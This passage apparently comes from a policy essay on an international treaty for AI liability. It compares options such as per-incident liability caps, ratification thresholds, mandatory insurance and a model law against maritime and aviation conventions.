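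Leaving out difficult provisions does not guarantee that states will join a treaty either. Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI treaty gave up firm duties on private companies to attract more states, and campaign groups warned that the result would be a declaration of principles with little force. Two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it. It is too early to call the treaty a failure, since the Hague Rules had no more ratifications at the same stage.

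Any limit of liability would also need a unit, as sea cargo limits use packages and kilograms. For AI the likely unit is an incident, which would raise a question much like the old dispute over whether a container of forty packages counts as one package or forty. Suppose the limit is $1 million per incident, and a faulty update to a chatbot costs 10,000 users $1,000 each. Each user recovers $100 if the update counts as one incident, but the full $1,000 if every bad answer counts as a separate incident.

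An automatic inflation adjustment like the Montreal Convention's would keep inflation from eroding a limit on AI liability, as it has eroded the 1979 cargo limits. It would not account for models becoming able to do much more damage, but a committee that could raise the limit by tacit amendment, as in the oil conventions, could respond to that. Legislatures would then have to accept increases they had not voted on, and the United States could not block an increase alone, which may be enough to keep it out of the treaty. A limit tied to the developer's revenue would adjust without amendment, but it would be very low for a new company with a dangerous model and few customers.

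### Who has to join, and who has to insure

If a treaty needed only a fixed number of ratifications, states that import AI could bring it into force without the United States or China. It would then look much like the Basel Protocol or the Hamburg Rules, with a fair number of members but few of the countries where defendants are based. The Montreal Convention's solution, under which the new rules apply only between members, is less useful for AI. Any two countries with an air route between them gained something by joining, but two AI importers such as Kenya and Peru have few AI claims against each other.

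A threshold based on market share would protect early members from that outcome, but it would give the largest developer states a veto. The treaty would also have to define how market share is measured. Revenue, computing capacity and number of users would each produce a different ranking, and companies treat much of this information as confidential. Missing cargo reports helped delay the HNS Convention, even though tonnes of chemicals are easier to count than AI use.

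The oil conventions suggest a way for importing states to act without the developers' governments. These states could require companies to carry insurance against harm to third parties in order to sell AI services in their markets. In the Medicare case the agent was not on sale anywhere, so the requirement would have to apply to the company and cover all its models, including those it was still testing. The EU probably has a large enough market to impose such terms, and a group of importing states acting together might too.

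The insurance requirement has considerable drawbacks. A developer could withdraw from a small market instead of buying cover, leaving its customers there without the service. Insurers might not cover the larger risks, and someone would have to check the insurers themselves, as the worries about the dark tanker fleet show. The United States might treat the requirement as a trade barrier. Open-weight models also have no equivalent of a port where cover could be checked, since anyone can download a copy from abroad. A fund that all commercial developers paid into could compensate the victims of such models, but those developers would then be insuring companies that release their models for free.

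### A model law or a treaty on judgments first

A model law needs no ratification. UNCITRAL or another body could draft a statute on AI liability, and each parliament could enact it when it chose. A treaty could still follow, as the Hague Rules followed Canada's 1910 Act.

Each parliament could alter a model law before enacting it, and national versions of the Hague-Visby Rules differ considerably. A deployer working in ten countries might face ten definitions of "developer". States that had enacted the model law would have less reason to negotiate a treaty, and the model law could not oblige an American court to enforce a foreign judgment. These defects are minor for Australia, which can legislate alone and probably collect on its judgments in California, but they matter more to countries that cannot.

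The remaining option is a treaty on courts and judgments alone, which would let each state decide for itself when a developer is liable. The Beijing Convention on sales of ships, which had a similarly limited aim, took effect quickly. To be useful for AI, the treaty would have to cover financial loss and cases in which the developer acted in one country and the harm occurred in another. The Hague Judgments Convention's main provision on harm outside a contract covers neither.

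Developer states would find it hard to promise to enforce awards made under foreign laws they had no part in writing, possibly with no limit on the amount. Britain's shipowners preferred one treaty to a collection of colonial statutes for much the same reason. American developers might therefore decide they would be better off with common liability rules if the United States promised to enforce other countries' judgments without a cap, but the United States would have to make that promise first.
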